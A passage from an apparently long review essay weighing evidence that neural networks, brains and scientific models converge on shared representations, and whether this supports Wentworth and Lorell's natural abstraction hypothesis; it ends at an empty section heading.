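Most language models in studies of convergence are transformers. Mamba is an exception, because it carries a running summary of the text forward instead of using attention to look back at earlier words. *NinaXander* (2026) describes a study in which Wang and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to compare Mamba with transformers. Most of the features were similar, and so were the circuits that continue repeated patterns. According to *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (2026), the models were Mamba-130m, which is tiny by current standards, and Pythia. The result suggests that the shared features don't depend on attention, but they could still come from similar data or from the shared objective of predicting the next token.

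Architecture can nevertheless inflate similarity scores. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang found that untrained language models were more similar than trained ones on both CKA and the neighbour score (0.592 versus 0.435, with k = 5). They conclude that training drives models apart from a common starting point. Untrained networks may instead score higher because they preserve the surface form of the text. The 800 test problems came from four benchmarks with distinctive formats, which might be enough to give each problem similar neighbours across networks. Shang and colleagues, using their own measure, found almost no similarity between untrained models.

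Usama and Chang also report that 14 models were more similar on problems that most of them failed (CKA of 0.897) than on problems that most of them solved (0.830), although mathematics showed the reverse (0.76 for hard problems and 0.89 for easy ones). The overall result seems to contradict the idea that models converge by representing reality accurately, but the CKA scores are hard to trust. With only about 200 problems in each group, Gröger and colleagues' formula gives a CKA of roughly 0.93 for pure noise in layers of 3,000 neurons. The more reliable neighbour score shows a similar gap (0.645 for hard problems and 0.584 for easy ones).

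*Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) reports that three of four language models reliably grouped concepts from the same topic, but only Mistral reliably grouped synonyms that look quite different. It suggests that the models share the statistics of their training text more than any deeper abstraction. Huh and colleagues' theory predicts that models will converge on co-occurrence statistics, so the finding is a bigger problem for natural abstractions than for the Platonic hypothesis.

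### Molecules, materials and proteins

Models of matter offer a different test, because the same physical laws govern everything they represent. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared 59 models. Many were interatomic potentials, which predict a structure's energy and the forces on its atoms from the atoms' positions. Others took in molecules written as strings of characters, protein sequences or protein structures, and a few were general language models. The researchers compared the models' last hidden layers, mainly with CKNNA.

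On small molecules, some string-based models were more similar to the interatomic potentials than any vision model was to a language model in Huh and colleagues' study. This is less surprising given that the strings specify which atoms are bonded, and for these small, stable molecules the bonds determine most of the extra information in the three-dimensional coordinates. Models of protein sequences and models of protein structures were nearly twice as similar to each other as the most similar cross-modal pairs for small molecules.

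Edamadaka and colleagues also found that potentials with smaller energy errors were more similar to the most accurate one, UMA Medium. This may reflect convergence on the underlying physics, but shared training data could also contribute. The test structures came from OMat24, a collection of materials that UMA and many of the other models had learned from, and training on it could make a model both more accurate on these structures and more like UMA. Differences in training data can't be the whole explanation, because the trend also appeared within families of models that differed in size but had the same training data.

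The trend was similar on QM9, a set of small molecules, where the most accurate model was a version of Orb V3. The exception was MACE-OFF, which was accurate but had representations unlike those of the other strong models. Edamadaka and colleagues suggest that it had learned a solution that works only for a narrow range of molecules, since Orb V3 does much better on a broader chemical benchmark. But MACE-OFF was trained on molecules, while Orb V3 and most of the other potentials were trained on materials, so the rival explanation, shared training data, would also predict this exception.

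The clearest contrast was between OMat24 and OMol25, a collection of larger and more complex molecules that were unfamiliar to most of the potentials:

| | Familiar materials (OMat24) | Unfamiliar molecules (OMol25) |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | Some models strong, others weak | Nearly all weak |
| Similarity | Strong models alike, weak models each different | Nearly all alike, with little information about the structures |
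| Main influence on which models are most alike | Training data | Architecture |

On familiar materials, an eSEN model trained on OMat24 was more similar to EqV2, a different architecture trained on the same data, than to an eSEN model trained on another dataset. On unfamiliar molecules, the models lost features needed to represent the structures accurately, and models with the same architecture lost them in similar ways.

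These groupings by data and architecture fit the rival explanation well. If the models had learned general laws of matter, larger molecules should not have caused such a collapse, and Edamadaka and colleagues accept that today's models "do not yet encode truly universal structure". A defender of the Platonic hypothesis can reply that it is about broadly trained systems, whereas these potentials were trained narrowly. But the result also shows that models can be highly similar because they are missing the same information. A similarity score on unfamiliar inputs is therefore hard to interpret without checking performance.

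One comparison suggests that training can partly substitute for architecture. Some potentials have rotational symmetry built in, so rotating a structure rotates the predicted forces with it. Orb V3 has no such constraint, but a version trained with a penalty for violating the symmetry closely resembled the models with built-in symmetry, while a version trained without the penalty did not. The two versions also calculate forces differently, so the penalty may not be the only cause of this difference.

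### Captions and the information two modalities share

Comparisons between vision and language models avoid most direct overlap in training data, as Shang and colleagues point out in defence of their results. But people write the captions, and someone who describes a photograph as "a dog on a sofa" has already divided the scene into human categories and left out the rest. A language model therefore learns from what people noticed and thought worth mentioning, not from an independent measurement of the world. People also choose what to photograph, and they often put the things they have names for in the centre of the picture.

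Similarity between DINOv2 and a language model is thus reasonable evidence that the way a vision model arranges images fits human descriptions. It is weaker evidence that any learner would arrange them the same way. Galaxy images and spectra avoid this problem, but the scores between them were below 1%, though well above chance.

How much information two modalities share also matters. Tjandrasuwita, Ekbote and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Emergence of Multimodal Representation Alignment*, made artificial pairs of inputs:

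x₁ = [common part, part unique to 1]

x₂ = φ([common part, part unique to 2])

Here φ is a reversible transformation that makes the second input look different without removing information. The researchers trained a separate network on each input to predict a label that depended on a fixed number of features, and they varied how many of those features were unique to one input. As that number rose, the highest CKA the networks reached fell. Deeper networks could make up for a complicated φ when the inputs shared most of the information, but depth helped much less when much of the information was unique.

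Tjandrasuwita and colleagues then degraded Huh and colleagues' Wikipedia pairs by deleting characters from the captions and replacing pixels with noise. The highest neighbour scores fell as the damage increased. Language-model performance correlated strongly with similarity to DINOv2 at 5% damage, but the correlation had vanished by 25%. Missing information may be only part of the reason, because garbled captions also differ from the text that language models learn from.

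On real datasets, the link between similarity and performance also depended on how much the modalities had in common. For pictures of digits paired with spoken digits, the correlations were 0.94 and 0.97. For four datasets about emotion, sentiment, humour and sarcasm, where words, faces and voices each add information, they ranged from −0.38 to 0.53. Both explanations are consistent with these results, since Huh and colleagues had already suggested that shared information limits how similar representations can become. But if that limit is low, larger models will not remove it.

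### Selection by researchers

Huh and colleagues acknowledge that models may converge partly because researchers make similar design choices. Researchers often try to build systems that reason and perform like people, which could lead to human-like representations even if other kinds of intelligence are possible. They also cite Hooker's idea of a "hardware lottery", in which a method succeeds partly because it suits the computers available at the time. If most laboratories use similar hardware, they may converge on similar designs for reasons unrelated to the structure of the world.

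Selection could even produce the trend for more competent models to be more alike. If laboratories tried a hundred designs and kept the few that did best on tests written by people, those few could share whatever traits raise scores on the tests, and models with higher scores would be more alike. Huh and colleagues measured competence with tests of this kind, including VTAB and HellaSwag. But many of these tests are about real objects and events, so a model that passes them has probably learned something true about the world. Researchers can't easily use existing models to separate selection for human-like behaviour from selection for accuracy.

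The evidence is strongest that the training objective, including the choice of task, affects similarity. Similarity changed when Li and colleagues used different labels for the same pictures, and when Balestriero and LeCun used different objectives on the same captions. The evidence for training data is nearly as strong, and in the models of materials, data affected similarity more than architecture did when the inputs were familiar. But the best-controlled experiment on data varied only the overlap within a single collection.

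No experiment seems to have varied selection by researchers, which would require developing capable models without reference to human benchmarks. Training models on separate sources of data is more practical. *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models* (Raugel and Szafraniec, 2025) describes versions of DINOv3 trained from scratch on everyday photographs, satellite images or biological images, and compares them with brains. Comparing such models with one another at several sizes would show whether differences caused by their training data shrink with scale, as the Platonic hypothesis requires.

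## Comparison with brains and human judgments

Even a network trained on satellite images shares its design, learning procedure and makers with other networks. A human brain has much less in common with them. It is made of living cells, probably doesn't learn by the procedure engineers use, and gets its experience from years of moving around in the world rather than from separate pictures. If brains and networks still represent things in similar ways, common practices in the AI industry can't fully explain the similarity.

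Brain recordings also provide evidence about the last premise of the argument from networks to natural abstractions, that the shared abstractions are human ones. This evidence is only indirect, because much of the activity in the visual system reflects edges and contrast rather than concepts. Researchers therefore also compare networks with people's judgments, for instance by asking people which of three pictures is the odd one out.

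Huh and colleagues expect networks to resemble brains because both face the same problem of finding the structure in images, sounds and text. They add that human vision evolved for tasks that engineers now give to networks, such as detecting and classifying things. These shared tasks make the similarity less surprising but also less informative, since they could be its cause.

### Predicting a brain from a network

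Most of this work uses functional MRI (fMRI) or magnetoencephalography (MEG) recordings. fMRI tracks blood oxygen in voxels, small blocks of tissue that each contain many thousands of neurons. MEG measures magnetic fields outside the head, which locates activity less precisely than fMRI but gives much better timing.

The usual measure is the encoding score. A researcher shows the same pictures to a person and a network, then looks for weights W that predict the brain activity Y from the network's vectors X:

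minimise over W: ‖Y − XW‖² + λ‖W‖²

The second term penalises large weights. The score is the correlation between predicted and measured activity on pictures left out of the fit, where 1 is a perfect correlation and 0 is none.

Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and DINOv3*, used this score to separate the effects of model size, amount of training and type of image. They trained eight versions of the vision model DINOv3 from scratch. The fMRI data came from eight people who each viewed 10,000 natural scenes, and the MEG data from four people who viewed 22,500 pictures of objects.

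Training raised the average score across voxels from 0.03 to 0.09, and the best voxel reached 0.45. The average reached half its final value after about 2% of the training. The order of the network's layers also roughly matched the order of visual processing in the brain. Early layers best predicted the first responses and the regions near V1, where visual input first reaches the cortex. Later layers best predicted later responses and more distant regions. The match was strong for timing but weaker for location, with a correlation of 0.38 between a region's distance from V1 and the depth of its best layer.

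The network matched V1 early in training and the prefrontal cortex last. The regions it matched later also tend to expand more between infancy and adulthood, with a correlation of 0.88. This suggests a parallel with child development but does not establish one, because all the recordings came from adults.

The 2025 version of the study, by Raugel and Szafraniec, gives these average scores for four sizes of model trained on the same 1.7 billion images:

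| Parameters | Encoding score |
|---|---|
| 21 million | 0.096 |
| 86 million | 0.101 |
| 300 million | 0.105 |
| 1.1 billion | 0.107 |

The 0.09 above comes from a separate analysis of a model with 7 billion parameters and may not be on the same scale. Larger models are consistently more similar to the brain, mostly because they better predict higher regions such as parts of the frontal lobe. But the gains are small, with each increase of about four times in size in the table adding 0.005, 0.004 and 0.002 in turn.

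The comparison of image types is the most relevant to shared data. Raugel and Szafraniec trained three copies of the 300-million-parameter model, each on 10 million images of one type: everyday photographs, satellite images or microscope images of cells. Brain similarity rose during training in all three, so a network can become somewhat brain-like without seeing anything a person normally sees. The copy trained on everyday photographs still scored highest in most regions, even in V1, where one might expect simple features such as edges to be useful for any kind of image.

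Both the world's general visual structure and the choice of pictures therefore seem to matter. The researchers compared image types at only one model size, so they couldn't tell whether the gap between image types shrinks as models get larger.

The 2026 version adds seven other vision models, including convolutional networks and models trained with text. Training made all of them more similar to the brain. The trained models also had similar scores, while the untrained versions' scores varied more.

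### Inputs on which networks agree

In *Universality of representation in biological and artificial neural networks* (2024), Hosseini, Casto and colleagues tested whether the features networks share with one another are also the ones they share with brains, which an average score can't show. They selected sentences and images according to how similarly a set of networks represented them, then compared the networks with brain recordings for the same inputs. The networks matched the brain better on inputs they represented similarly than on those they represented differently.

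Agreement among networks predicts agreement with brains, which is more informative than a high average. If each network resembled the brain for its own reasons, this relationship would have no obvious explanation. A shared core would explain it, but it might also arise because some inputs are easier and improve the results of every comparison. The 2024 study used whole groups of inputs, and Hosseini and colleagues developed their measure of dispersion partly to study single pictures.

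A different picture-by-picture comparison gave a less favourable result. *Barycentric alignment for instance-level comparison of neural representations* (2026) measured how consistent the representations of each picture are within a pool from human visual cortex, and did the same for pools from artificial networks such as ResNets. The two sets of scores were barely correlated, even for high-level visual regions, whose role is closest to the object recognition that many networks learn.

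The two findings don't strictly conflict, because a network can match a brain best on the pictures networks agree about even if brain representations agree most on other pictures. Noise in fMRI could also hide a real correlation between agreement among networks and agreement among brains. Still, the failure to find that correlation makes it hard to argue that some pictures have one obvious representation that every visual system finds.

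The evidence for a shared core is stronger when researchers compare dimensions instead of pictures. Chen and Bonner (2024), in *Universal Dimensions of Visual Representation*, examined hundreds of thousands of dimensions from varied vision networks and found a common set, which brains also share. Consistent with this, Mahner and colleagues found that models with more universal dimensions better predict monkey brain activity.

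### Language models and people looking at pictures

*Convergent Evolution across Modalities, Scales and Training Trajectories* (Shen, Zhao and colleagues) compared 594 vision models and 36 language models with fMRI recordings of four people viewing natural scenes. The vision models received the scenes, and the language models received captions of them. The researchers used CKA to compare the models' layers with 180 regions of the cortex.

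Better models were more similar to the brain, with a correlation between performance and similarity of 0.89 for language models and 0.53 for vision models. After controlling for model size, the correlations fell to 0.54 and 0.31. Some of the original correlation is therefore associated with size, which matters because wide layers can inflate CKA. The remaining correlations suggest that capability is also related to similarity, as it was for the galaxy models and the models of EEG recordings.

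The vision models mainly matched the brain's visual hierarchy. The language models matched limbic regions, which are involved in emotion and memory, and the default-mode network, which is active when people remember or imagine things. A language model can therefore match some of the brain activity of a person looking at a picture while having little in common with the regions that process visual detail. This may be partly because the captions leave out most of that detail.

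Shen and colleagues also report that brain similarity rises before performance does. Past similarity helped to predict later performance in nine of ten tests, while past performance helped to predict later similarity in three. They infer that brain-like structure forms early and supports later learning. But training could raise similarity and performance separately, with similarity levelling off sooner.

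When the researchers grouped models by which brain regions they matched, the models clustered first by architecture and then by modality, and the grouping had almost no relation to benchmark results. Equally capable models can therefore resemble different parts of the brain, which fits poorly with the idea that models converge on a single endpoint.

### Mineault's gaps

The neuroscientist Patrick Mineault disputes that vision models and brains are still converging. His *Platonic Representations in visual cortex* (November 2026) describes four gaps between networks and visual cortex, including a predictive gap and a geometry gap.

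Networks predict only about half of the variance in the responses of neurons in inferior temporal (IT) cortex, a high-level visual area. That figure has barely changed in ten years, although vision models have improved greatly. Mineault cites work by Linsley, Feng and Serre, who found that networks scoring above about 70% on a recognition test explain less of the variance in the responses of high-level visual neurons than somewhat weaker networks do. Gokce and Schrimpf also found that similarity to neural activity stops improving as training data increase.

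These findings could be consistent with Shen and colleagues' positive correlation. Their vision models ranged from about 1 million to 1 billion parameters, so a steep rise among weak models could outweigh a plateau or decline among the strongest. Raugel and Szafraniec's shrinking gains also look more like a flattening curve than one approaching a perfect match. However, the studies used different recordings and measures, so this explanation is only a plausible guess.

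The evidence on human judgments is more divided. Linsley and colleagues found that the most accurate networks also agree less well with people's judgments, while Gokce and Schrimpf found that similarity to human behaviour keeps improving with more data. The findings may differ partly because greater accuracy is not the same as more data. A network can come to behave more like a person without its internal activity becoming more like a brain's.

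Mineault's geometry gap concerns what networks represent that brains do not. Muzellec and Kar reversed the usual test by predicting a network's units from brain activity, and found this harder than predicting brain activity from the network. Mineault concludes that networks represent more dimensions than brains do, including many brittle features that don't help them generalise. Training networks on images altered to cause mistakes discourages such features, and Muzellec and Kar found that brain activity predicts networks trained this way more accurately, which supports Mineault's conclusion.

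Recordings cover only a sample of an animal's neurons, and a small sample alone could produce some asymmetry. But sample size would not readily explain why the training method matters.

Mineault suggests that the extra dimensions and Chen and Bonner's shared ones both exist, though they might seem to contradict each other. Methods that give most weight to high-variance directions will detect a small common core and barely detect the many directions that each carry little variance.

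Mineault also argues that brains and networks strike different balances between capacity and robustness. In mouse V1, Stringer and colleagues found that the variance along the n-th largest direction falls roughly as

variance ∝ 1/n^α, with α close to 1

so the tenth direction has about a tenth of the variance of the first. They argue that this value is critical. With a smaller α, fine detail would carry so much weight that the response would no longer vary smoothly with the picture. With a larger α, the code would hold less information. Kong and colleagues found a similar value in monkeys.

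### Good predictions from unlike systems

The encoding score has a weakness that affects much of this evidence. Suppose that a network has two neurons and that a researcher wants to predict one voxel (the numbers are invented):

| Item | Network | Voxel |
|---|---|---|
| apple | (10, 1) | 1 |
| orange | (0, 1) | 1 |
| car | (10, 0) | 0 |

A weight of 0 on the first neuron and 1 on the second predicts the voxel perfectly. But the network places the apple ten times as far from the orange as from the car, while the voxel responds identically to the two fruits. Testing on new pictures wouldn't reveal this mismatch, because the same weights could still predict the voxel's responses. A high encoding score therefore shows that the network contains the information needed to predict the brain, but the network may still arrange things differently.

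*Modeling Visual Cortex with Layerwise Multiscale Manifold Capacity Maximization* (2026) makes the same point about regressions that use many model neurons, and finds that trained networks are easier to distinguish from untrained ones when the regression may use only a few. This suggests that part of an untrained network's apparent similarity to the brain comes from the flexibility of the regression. In Raugel and colleagues' study, the untrained network had a third of the trained network's average score.

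Controlling neurons is a harder test of a model than predicting their responses. The Kempner Institute's *Parametric Neural Control Differentiates Top Neural Network Models of Primate Visual Cortex* (2026) describes models that seemed to predict monkeys' neurons equally well. Researchers then used each model to design series of images meant to drive a neuron through 11 firing rates, some far outside its usual range, and some models did this better than others. The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026) covers a debate between Mineault and Bing Wen Brunton over whether predicting the brain amounts to explaining it.

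Shen and colleagues' results avoid the problem with flexible regression because CKA involves no fitted weights, but they are still subject to CKA's own problems. Noise in brain recordings lowers scores, so a low score is weak evidence of a real difference.

### How independent are brains?

Language models learn from text written by people, so their similarity to human brains may come partly from the categories in that text. This is less of a problem for vision models trained without text, although people chose both their training pictures and the test pictures. For example, the images in Raugel and colleagues' MEG data cover 1,800 named kinds of object.

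The networks trained on satellite and cell images are the best available answer to this objection, because they became somewhat brain-like from pictures that look little like human experience. *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* (2026) draws a similar but more general distinction. It accepts that brains and networks share some representations but argues that systematic differences between perceptual systems contradict strong claims of universality.

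Monkeys offer another check because they have visual systems much like ours but no human language or culture. Wang (2026), in *Visual Categorization*, reports that monkeys can extend many visual categories to new pictures, including animate and inanimate things, but fail on categories defined by culture. They behave more like networks trained only on images than like humans.

The result suggests that any good visual learner can learn some human categories on its own but has to learn others from people. A network trained on human text could learn both kinds, and its agreement with human judgments would not reveal which were which.

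## Whether convergence supports the natural abstraction hypothesis

When two networks and a person all group animals together, the cause could be the animals themselves, the way the learners are built, or the way people chose the pictures. According to the natural abstraction hypothesis, the cause is mostly the animals. Wentworth and Lorell have turned part of this idea into a theorem that gives the exact conditions under which a concept in one mind must also be present in another.

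### Two agents and a box of gas

In the theorem, two agents, Alice and Bob, each build a probabilistic model of the same environment. Both models include two observable variables, X₁ and X₂, and the agents agree on the probability of every combination of values these variables can take. Their models may still use completely different latent variables, which are unobserved quantities that explain why the observations are correlated. Wentworth and Lorell take this problem from the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, who stressed that two theories can make identical predictions while working very differently internally.

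Suppose Alice and Bob are studying a sealed box of gas that has settled to a single temperature. X₁ is the detailed state of the molecules in the left half, and X₂ is the detailed state of those in the right half. To keep the numbers small, we assume each half has only four possible states, two cold and two hot. The halves always have the same temperature, so there are eight possible combinations, which we assume are equally likely.

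Alice's latent variable is the temperature, which has two useful properties:

- Mediation: once Alice knows the temperature, the two halves are independent. If the gas is cold, the exact state of the left half gives no clue to which of its two cold states the right half is in.
- Redundancy: either half on its own reveals the temperature.

A latent variable with both properties is a natural latent. In a real gas, these properties hold only approximately. A small chunk of gas gives a very precise estimate of the temperature, and chaotic collisions make the details of well-separated chunks almost independent.

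Bob's latent has to mediate, since otherwise his model would leave some of the connection between the halves unexplained, but it doesn't have to be redundant. He might track the exact state of the left half, which also mediates, because someone who already knows that state learns nothing more about the right half by looking at the left again. Bob's latent contains two bits of information, and one of them is the temperature. This follows from the theorem, which says that if Alice's latent is natural, it is a function of any mediating latent Bob could choose.

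When both properties hold exactly, the proof takes a few lines. Call the temperature T and Bob's latent B. By redundancy, some function of the left half gives T, and so does some function of the right half. Let p be the probability, given B, that T has a particular value, such as "hot". Because B mediates, the readings from the two halves are independent given B, so the probability that both are "hot" is p × p. But the readings always match, so this probability is also just p:

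p = p²

Only 0 and 1 satisfy this equation. Anyone who knows B therefore knows T. Agreement on observations matters because it ensures the readings match in Bob's model as well as Alice's.

Redundancy is also necessary for the guarantee. Bob could choose X₁ or X₂ as his latent, since each trivially mediates. Alice's latent is therefore guaranteed to be a function of his only if X₁ alone and X₂ alone each determine it.

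If the two properties hold only approximately, the uncertainty about Alice's latent that remains after learning Bob's is at most

mediation error + 2 × redundancy error

measured in bits. Wentworth and Lorell illustrate this with a coin of unknown bias, where every bias from 0 to 1 is equally likely. Someone flips it 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then does the same again. The two batches are independent given the bias, so the mediation error is zero. The second batch almost always reveals which side won the first, with an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits, mostly from coins that are nearly fair. The bias therefore determines the winning side to within about 0.12 bits.

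### Almost agreeing is not enough

The theorem still holds with small errors in mediation and redundancy, but not with small disagreements between the two agents. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* gives a counterexample with a channel that carries a million-bit message. Alice is nearly certain that the output copies the input, and Bob is nearly certain that the output is unrelated noise. Each gives the other's view a probability of about 1 in 2⁵⁰. About 50 bits of evidence would persuade either of them, very few compared with the million in the message, yet Alice's natural latent is the whole message and Bob's is empty.

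This is a serious limitation for applying the theorem to neural networks, which never agree exactly. It also resembles Nielsen and colleagues' finding that networks with nearly equal predictions can have very different representations. Some readers replied that a little evidence should sometimes overturn a whole way of seeing things, just as a single experiment can decide between two theories of the brain. A later addition to the post shows that one natural latent carries over between agents who nearly agree. This latent is built by resampling each observable given the others, and the guarantee weakens as the number of observables grows.

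Chan, Lang and Jenner raised a different objection in 2023, that results of this kind concern information and ignore how a system encodes it. A good cipher preserves all the information in a message, but nobody without the key can recover it in practice. Likewise, Alice's concept could be a function of Bob's that can't feasibly be computed. Wentworth accepted the criticism. The 2025 theorem still doesn't address encoding, but its error bounds do answer another of their objections, that the earlier results mostly described infinite limits.

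### What similarity scores leave out

Wentworth and Lorell cite Huh and colleagues' paper as evidence of convergence. But a similarity score doesn't test for mediation or redundancy, and the box of gas example shows that similar geometry can be very different from shared variables.

Suppose two networks each represent the four states of the left half as four equidistant points. Their geometries are identical, so every similarity measure gives a perfect score. But neither network places the two hot states closer to each other than to the other two, so temperature is no more prominent than any other way of splitting the four states into pairs.

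Now suppose that networks G and H process all eight combinations. Let T be 1 for hot and −1 for cold. Let u be 1 or −1 depending on which of its two states at that temperature the left half is in, and let v be the same for the right half. The networks compute these vectors:

- Network G: (T, 2u)
- Network H: (T, 2v)

Both networks encode the temperature exactly in a dedicated neuron. Their linear CKA is only 1/17, or about 0.06, because each network gives more weight to a detail that the other lacks than to the temperature. Similar geometry is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for two networks to share a variable.

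A direct test would take a candidate variable and two separate observations, then check that either observation determines the variable, that the two observations are independent given the variable, and that the second network's representation also determines it. The galaxy studies come closest, since they predict the same physical quantities from different telescopes' images. But linear predictors recovered redshift only partly, so the first condition, redundancy, holds loosely at best for linear prediction.

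Language models satisfy one of the conditions by design. A model's probabilities for the next token depend on the preceding text only through its final vector, so in the model's own distribution that vector mediates between the text and the next token. The theorem then implies that the vector determines anything that can be inferred from the text alone and also from the next token alone. But a single token reveals very little, since a word like "the" doesn't indicate the subject of a page. Over a longer continuation, the model can also use its earlier vectors, so the final vector alone no longer mediates.

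### Similarity and its growth

The first of the five premises, that separately trained networks represent the same inputs in similar ways, is the most secure. It looks weakest when vision and language networks are compared at fine scale, but even there the similarity is far above chance.

The second premise, that similarity grows with size or capability, is less certain because calibration and results from newer language models both weakened the evidence for it. However, the trend in neighbour scores remained after calibration.

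The natural abstraction hypothesis may not need this premise. In a reply to a critic, Wentworth said that systems with very different senses may have to be quite capable before their concepts converge. People can't see infrared light or radio waves, but both became useful concepts as human abilities grew. On this view, similarity between vision and language models should rise at first. If it then levels off, the models may already have the concepts that their data support. A rising trend is therefore mild evidence for the hypothesis, but a flat trend hardly counts against it, which makes the hypothesis easier to defend than Huh and colleagues' claim but also harder to test.

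### Is shared data a confound?

One objection to the third premise, that the world explains the similarity, is that today's networks learn from much the same internet data. This is not an objection to the theorem, which applies only if Alice and Bob agree on the observations, and shared data is one way to bring that about. Similarly, a person who has never come across a laptop has no concept of one, and nobody would count that against the hypothesis.

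Networks can agree on observations because of the world or because of how someone assembled the dataset. For example, a collection of photographs might come from two agencies, one of which prints a grey strip down both sides of every picture. Either half of a picture then reveals the agency. By the theorem, any latent that fully explains how the two halves are related must also determine the agency, so every network that models the collection well enough will represent it. The theorem holds in this case, but the networks share a representation of the picture's publisher, which comes from how the dataset was assembled.

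People's choices of pictures and captions can have the same effect, though it is harder to see. The theorem guarantees translation between models of the same data, whatever produced the data, so we can't use it to separate the influence of those choices from the influence of the world.

A defender can reply that people are part of the world, so anyone who has to predict human behaviour will need many human categories, including arbitrary ones. That is a good reason to expect AI systems trained on human data to understand people, but it gives no reason to expect the same concepts in a mind that never had to deal with us.

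The most useful comparisons therefore keep the world the same and change who selects the data. Raugel and Szafraniec's networks trained on satellite images or images of cells come close to this, as do the comparisons of galaxy images with spectra. Both suggest that the world itself contributes to convergence, but nobody has measured how much.

### The world or the learner?

Even if the question about the data were settled, the convergence might be due to the learners. Harwood (2024) argues in *Abstractions are not Natural* that systems share abstractions almost entirely because the systems themselves are similar. For example, a learner with a black-and-white camera won't form a concept of blue, however long it watches the same scene as a learner with a colour camera.

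His main example is a game on a board of 6 × 6 pixels, each black or white. A player moves a cursor and can flip the pixel beneath it. One player scores points for black pixels in the top half and white pixels in the bottom half. A second player, identical in every other way, scores points for white pixels around the rim and black pixels in the 4 × 4 square inside it. If both have to keep their programs short, the first will probably develop the concepts "top half" and "bottom half", and the second "rim" and "middle". Without that limit, a player could list what to do at each of the 36 pixels and form no concepts.

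One reader answered that if both players shared a board, each would need the other's concepts to predict what happened next. A simpler reply is that the board starts in a random configuration, so if the pixels are independent, no part of it carries information about any other part, and the only natural latent is the empty one. The game shows that goals can create abstractions in a world that has no natural ones, but not what happens in a world full of gases, gears and animals, where distant parts do carry information about one another.

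Wentworth agreed with Harwood that systems must face mostly the same environment to converge. In Wentworth's view, though, they don't need the same goals, constraints or senses, as long as these reward general-purpose abilities and the systems acquire those abilities. Wentworth says that if such systems still failed to converge, that would be one of the clearest ways to falsify the hypothesis.

The proviso about general ability is reasonable, but defenders of the hypothesis could use it to dismiss any system with odd concepts as not capable enough. Harwood warns that with enough conditions, the hypothesis would claim only that identical systems form identical abstractions. He would be more impressed by a specific abstraction that persisted across systems with different senses, constraints and goals. Research on representational convergence has barely begun to provide such evidence, because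 most of the networks it studies have similar designs and are trained on a few common objectives.

*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* takes a middle position. It accepts that learners converge, and predicts that aliens would have concepts of arithmetic, approximate objects, and probably containers and tools. But it attributes convergence to similar pressures on learners, above all the pressure to compress, and allows that a change in architecture or training could undo it. On this view, natural latents are one important source of convergence among several. Almost any result that supports the natural abstraction hypothesis also supports this weaker hypothesis, including similarity between today's networks. Researchers could distinguish the two by testing whether the shared concepts persist when the learners change.

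One reply to the post was that the most important pressures, to predict well and to use time and memory efficiently, are close to universal. If those pressures are enough, the two hypotheses nearly coincide. Wentworth and Lorell make a similar argument from their theorem. A natural latent is the smallest variable that mediates, which should make it useful to a predictor with limited capacity. It is also the largest variable that can be read from every part, which should suit a system that can't rely on any single input. They expect such systems to use natural latents but haven't proved it. The theorem shows that Bob's latent contains Alice's concept, but Bob might never use that concept separately.

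Another objection comes from physics and concerns the gas example itself. To define the entropy of a gas, a physicist has to divide its possible states into cells, and the laws of motion don't determine their size. Temperature also has no single microscopic basis. In a simple gas it corresponds to the average energy of the molecules' motion, but light has a temperature too and contains no molecules. More generally, physics uses different theories at different scales, and the limits that connect them are often far from smooth. Networks trained on photographs and text might therefore be converging on the concepts that suit the scale at which people live. Networks trained on quantum simulations or maps of the cosmos might learn different ones.

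The point about light does little to weaken the case for natural latents. Two regions of a box of radiation share a temperature just as two regions of a gas do, and mediation and redundancy don't depend on what the temperature consists of. The point about scale is more serious, because Wentworth and Lorell assume that Alice and Bob have found a common way to divide the world into observables, and agents that live at very different scales might not have found one. Someone who raises this objection would want to see networks trained at different scales arrive at concepts that translate into one another. Wentworth argues in his slides *Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* that low-dimensional summaries must be common because science succeeds, but success at many scales doesn't show that one set of concepts works for all of them.

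### Summaries and details

The fourth premise is that networks share abstractions, meaning low-dimensional summaries. Vision and language networks agree on broad categories but disagree on details, which at first sight is what we would expect if they shared such summaries.

However, the rival explanations predict the same pattern. Huh and colleagues' theory doesn't mention summaries, but it also predicts coarse agreement when captions leave out details. If the agreement came from how people label things, we would also expect the models to share the labels and little else.

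The pattern also fits the hypothesis less well than it seems. A language model misses the pose of a car if the caption doesn't mention it, but pose isn't noise. It can be inferred from either the front or the back of the car, which makes it a redundant variable in the photograph, and any model that explains how the two ends go together should contain it. The division therefore reflects what the two kinds of data contain rather than the difference between natural abstractions and irrelevant detail.

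Very long captions should remove that difference, but similarity levelled off as captions grew. This would count against the hypothesis only if distances show which variables a model contains. Distances also depend on how much weight each variable gets, as networks G and H show, and the theorem does not limit those weights.

Chan, Lang and Jenner propose a more specific version of the hypothesis, in which the shared concepts form a roughly discrete set. If they do, there should be few cases where two networks only partly share a concept. The evidence is mixed. Recognisable concepts recur across vision models, but sparse autoencoders don't all find the same features even in a single network.

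The theorem can't settle this premise either, because it doesn't require natural latents to be small. Alice's million-bit message, for example, is a natural latent. Chan, Lang and Jenner noted in 2023 that the earlier theorems also failed to show that summaries are low-dimensional, and Wentworth conceded that he had overstated what they proved. The three advised readers to judge the main claims by examples and experiments, and thought interpretability research was already making progress on whether different systems learn the same abstractions.

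They also objected that what counts as redundant depends on how someone divides a system into variables, and this objection applies to the 2025 theorem too. Suppose two particles are always on the same side of a line. Either particle's position reveals the side. A physicist could equally well describe the pair by its centre of mass and the distance between the particles. The centre of mass reveals the side, but the distance doesn't, so the side is no longer redundant. Wentworth replied that physics is local, which favours variables that describe separate patches of space over ones that mix them. Jenner was sceptical, since physicists routinely use centres of mass.

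Similarity scores have a related weakness, because they depend on distances. A commenter on *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* pointed out that colours that form a tight cluster in one colour space may be scattered in another, and concluded that natural concepts need a natural space. Another commenter replied with an example in which points are drawn from two overlapping groups, then smoothly warped until no clusters are visible. Anyone who worked out how the points were generated could still guess fairly well which group each came from. A reversible change of coordinates within each observable preserves information, even when it changes the distances completely. This is another reason to look for shared variables directly.

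### Whose abstractions?

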